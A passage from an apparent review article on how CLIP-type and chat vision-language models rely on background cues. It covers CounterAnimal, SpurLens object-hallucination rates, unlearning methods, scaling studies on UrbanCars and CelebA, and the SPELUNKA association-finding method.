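| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 11.1 | 19.6 |

In each pair, the ImageNet network did better when the selection was based on CLIP and worse when it was based on the ImageNet network. Averaged over both selections, the losses were similar, with the ImageNet networks losing about 2.5 points less than CLIP at the base size and slightly more at the large size. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that models learn different background cues from the two kinds of training data, and that a test built for one kind can overstate the robustness of models trained on the other.

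The same caution applies to results that favour CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, but worse with ambiguous words such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. The test images included 50 spurious cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in an ImageNet network, which could make CLIP look more robust than it is.

Janouskova and colleagues later tested models on CounterAnimal's full images, and a vision-language model also came out ahead. SigLIP2 scored 91.95% on common backgrounds and 82.42% on rare ones, a drop of 9.5 points. ConvNeXt V2-Tiny, trained on ImageNet, dropped 15.6 points, from 87.26% to 71.62%. But SigLIP2 is far larger, and it made fewer mistakes on common backgrounds. Its error rate rose from 8.1% to 17.6% and ConvNeXt's from 12.7% to 28.4%, so both error rates were about 2.2 times as high on rare backgrounds.

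### Is the background to blame, or the animal?

The Arctic fox example suggests that some of the hard photographs would be hard on any background. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) by cutting the animals out. They used a segmentation model to outline everything in each photograph, greyed out all but one region, cropped to that region, and had CLIP classify the result. If the background caused the whole gap between the two groups, the gap should have disappeared.

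The gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it remained. The researchers chose the region that gave the correct label the highest probability, which nobody could do in practice, but a rule that did not use the label left almost the same gap, 8.8 points. Cut-outs can lose parts of an animal and still show its outline, so the background's share of the gap can only be estimated roughly, but it is probably well under 15 points.

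Rubinstein and colleagues also cite a test with AlphaCLIP, in which the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence because the background could still influence AlphaCLIP, which receives the whole photograph together with a mask marking where to focus.

The groups may also differ in ways other than background. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree has them folded and may sit behind branches. CounterAnimal measures how much harder the second kind of photograph is to classify, and only part of that difficulty comes from a background shortcut.

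### Why captions don't remove the cue

CLIP's training rewards it for matching each image to its own caption rather than to the captions of other images. If most pictures captioned "polar bear" contain snow, recognising snow helps with the matching. Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified version of this process with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. The object supplies a number with mean y and variance σ². The background supplies a less noisy number with mean μ × a, where a equals y in nearly all the training images. They prove that if

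μ ≥ (σ² + 2) / 2,

then the trained model is wrong on at least about half of the images in which a and y differ.

With σ² = 1, the condition requires a background signal at least 1.5 times as strong as the object's, so the theorem applies only when the background is the better cue during training. Even an ideal classifier would then follow the background, as in the two-cue calculation for cows and camels. The theorem gives no reason to expect CLIP to fail on a polar bear in plain view.

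An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the narrower point that captions offer no special protection against relying on the background. They put nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds, and 80% of the training images of each kind had that kind's usual colour. Fine-tuning CLIP with captions did not make it meaningfully more robust than ordinary training with labels, even when the captions named the background colour.

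### Missed objects and invented objects

Chat models that accept images combine a vision network, often CLIP's, with a language model. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, on CounterAnimal. Their accuracy fell by 8.3 and 10.0 points from easy to hard backgrounds, a smaller drop than for most CLIP models. However, they recognised fewer than half of the animals even on easy backgrounds, with only 20 labels to choose from.

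*SpurLens* tests chat models more directly, by asking whether an object is in a picture. It finds candidate cues automatically:

1. GPT-4, a language model, proposes up to 32 things that often appear with the object, such as a road with a fire hydrant.
2. A filter removes duplicates and proposals that share a word with the object's name. GPT-4 then answers further questions to weed out parts of the object (a laptop's screen) and things that are hard to detect (sunlight).
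3. The detector OWLv2 searches every image for each remaining cue and ranks the images by its confidence.
4. The chat model answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about the 50 or 100 images at each end of the ranking.

The researchers do this once with images that contain the object and once with images that don't. They then compute two gaps:

missed objects: P(yes | object, cue) − P(yes | object, no cue)

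invented objects: P(yes | no object, cue) − P(yes | no object, no cue).

For each object, they report the cue with the largest gap. The table gives averages across the kinds of object in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

| Model | Object present: "yes" with the cue | Object present: "yes" without it | Object absent: "yes" with the cue | Object absent: "yes" without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
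| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

All the models missed more objects without the usual cue, and the cue alone made them 5 to 23 times as likely to report an object that was absent. The paper reports that such false reports rose at least 18-fold on ImageNet photographs, but its figures for Qwen3.5 show a rise of about 10-fold, from 1.9% to 18.8%. For LLaVA, the most influential cue for the word "bird" was a feeder, much as it was for hummingbirds in ImageNet networks.

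Picking the largest of many gaps inflates the result, as it did in CounterAnimal. The researchers compared their gaps with a random baseline and found them too large to be due to chance. People who checked samples of the detector's output agreed with it about 90% of the time or more. Each figure is best read as the effect of an especially influential cue for that object.

Reporting an object that isn't there is a clearer error than missing one in an unusual place. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places. Part of that difference could be because a hydrant in a place like a warehouse may be small, half hidden or an unusual colour, and part because a model has some reason to be less sure of seeing one there. But if a street has no hydrant, "yes" is wrong however often streets have hydrants. The model could also have answered "no", whereas an ImageNet classifier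 has no label for an empty feeder. The background here meets the earlier test for a harmful spurious feature.

Even so, some of the objects counted as hallucinations may be in the photographs. COCO's annotators left many keyboards, dining tables and sports balls unlabelled, so the researchers excluded those three classes. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, and a picture labelled "bus" may well contain a hydrant. Unlabelled objects would be more common where the cue is present, which would exaggerate the gap between images with and without it.

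In another test, the researchers deleted the parts of each image that contained the object before the model processed them. On COCO images with a strong cue, three models still reported the object 35 to 40% of the time, compared with 15 to 16% on images without a strong cue. The hole may have revealed the object's shape, so these rates probably overstate the influence of the surroundings. Qwen2-VL also reported objects in 5.5% of tests with a completely black image, which background cues cannot explain.

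### Instructions and unlearning

Telling a model to focus on the object and ignore misleading surroundings raised the rate of invented objects for all three models tested on photographs of a cue without its object. LLaVA's rate, for example, rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. A similar instruction improved Qwen3-VL's score on Waterbirds, however, so the effect evidently depends on the model and the task.

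Asking the models to describe the image first worked better against invented objects, cutting LLaVA's rate to 5.6% and Qwen2-VL's from 9.5% to 4.0%. But in a separate set of photographs without the usual cue, it also made the two models recognise 10 to 13 points fewer of the objects that were there. The request had mostly made them less likely to answer "yes". *SpurLens* also found a gap of about 6 points in simple classifiers trained on a vision network's output, with no language model involved. If the vision part already mixes the object with its surroundings, instructions to the language part can have only a limited effect.

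*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) changes the model instead. One version sorts training images in much the same way as *SpurLens*. It keeps the model's answers on images that show the object without a strong cue, and trains it to unlearn "yes" on images that show only the cue. The loss is

L = L_retain + λ × L_forget,

where λ sets how strongly the model forgets. The paper reports fewer invented objects for LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with overall performance steady or better in most tests.

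The stated goal is for the model to assign an object a probability close to zero when only its usual context is present. That is right for an empty street. But when the image shows a blurred streak at a feeder, the model still needs to give the feeder some weight, and this version excludes images that show the object and cue together from training.

The chat models in these two studies are all small or old compared with the strongest models of late 2026, whose error rates could be quite different. The newest, Qwen3.5-9B, dates from February 2026, and GPT-4o-mini is from 2024.

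### Does a bigger model help?

On CounterAnimal, larger CLIP models lost less accuracy. Among those trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, the loss fell from 20.0 points for a base-sized model to 10.6 for the largest. Increasing the training set from 400 million to two billion images reduced the loss by only 1 to 2 points, while carefully filtered data reduced it by about 6 points at the large size.

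*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) examined scale more broadly. It tested 194 public CLIP-type models, from 16 families and 24 training datasets, without training them further. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. CelebA tested one cue, gender, which correlates with hair colour. UrbanCars tested two, the scene and a nearby object. Its images show a car pasted onto a city or country scene beside an object such as a traffic light or a cow, and the model must tell city types of car from country types. With two kinds each of car, scene and object, there are eight groups. Both tests measure worst-group accuracy.

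The researchers measured how closely the ranking of models by size matched their ranking by performance, using Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

| Test | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 0.05 | 0.41 |

Overall accuracy was a poor guide to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Two models with about 83% accuracy on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% in their worst groups, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the text prompts raised the correlation with size from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak.

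Larger models usually differ in other ways too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On average, scaling up raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points and lowered the UrbanCars score by 4.2 points, but the change in UrbanCars score varied widely. In one series of four models, the UrbanCars scores from smallest to largest were 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%. The 26 comparisons are all the possible pairs within 11 such series, so they are not independent.

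The pattern is clearer when only the smallest and largest models in each series are compared. The largest model did worse than the smallest in all five SigLIP and SigLIP2 series. In the other six, it did 6 to 8 points better in four, the same in one and 46 points worse in one. These results support the conclusion that size does not reliably help when several cues act together, but they are weak evidence that size generally does harm.

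The two studies of model size conflict less than they seem to, because larger models did better in both when the background was unusual, which is what CounterAnimal tests. On UrbanCars images where only the background contradicted the car, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.49, almost as high as when everything matched (0.52). It fell to 0.25 when only the extra object contradicted the car and to 0.16 when both did.

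The two studies disagree more about the amount of training data, which mattered little in CounterAnimal but mattered more than model size in UrbanCars. Wang and colleagues compared only a few datasets, while Sarridis and colleagues compared 24, ranging from 13 million images to 12.8 billion. Some of the correlation in UrbanCars may therefore come from very small datasets that produced poor models.

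Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful selection of training images with gains of up to 25 points. That figure comes from comparing models trained on a filtered dataset, DFNDR-2B (78.7%), with models trained on unfiltered web data of similar size (54.1%). DFNDR-2B comes from the project behind MobileCLIP2, the family with the highest UrbanCars score, so network design may also have contributed. Models trained on another filtered dataset, DFN-2B, averaged 62.8%, while those trained on the loosely filtered LAION-2B averaged 62.2%.

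### Finding associations nobody thought to test

UrbanCars and CelebA test cues that somebody already suspected. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, published in October, look for unexpected ones in image search, where there may be no labels and no correct answer. A captioning model describes every picture in a collection, and a language model extracts the things each caption mentions. The vision-language model under test then ranks the pictures for a query. For each thing e, the method computes

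Δ(e) = share of the top-ranked pictures that mention e − share of all the pictures that mention e.

A large positive Δ means the model favours pictures with e for that query. The method repeatedly resamples the collection and keeps only the differences that persist.

Mistakes in captions need not hide the direction of an association. If the captioner mentions e in a share α of the pictures that contain it and in a share β of those that don't, the expected measured difference is (α − β) times the true difference. With α = 60% and β = 10%, a true difference of 20 points shows up as 10. This assumes that the captioner's error rates are the same in the top-ranked pictures as in the rest. If the captioner describes prominent objects better, and the search model also ranks pictures with prominent objects higher, the method could show an association that doesn't exist.

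Parent and colleagues mostly studied people and products. For the query "person", the model AIMv2 over-represented pictures described as showing an Asian woman by 18.7 points and pictures described with the word "smiling" by 12.3 points. They could check 15 associations in a second collection of faces, and 14 had the same direction there. Across four datasets, what their method found also predicted which pictures a CLIP model would rank highly, with an average AUC of 0.93. They tested versions of CLIP, SigLIP and AIMv2, all older or fairly small.

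The method also recovered the artificial link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds. For wildlife pictures, it could show that a search for "bittern" favours pictures with reeds, even if nobody had suggested reeds in advance. It could not show whether this was a mistake, because Δ compares the top results with the rest of the collection regardless of which pictures contain a bittern.
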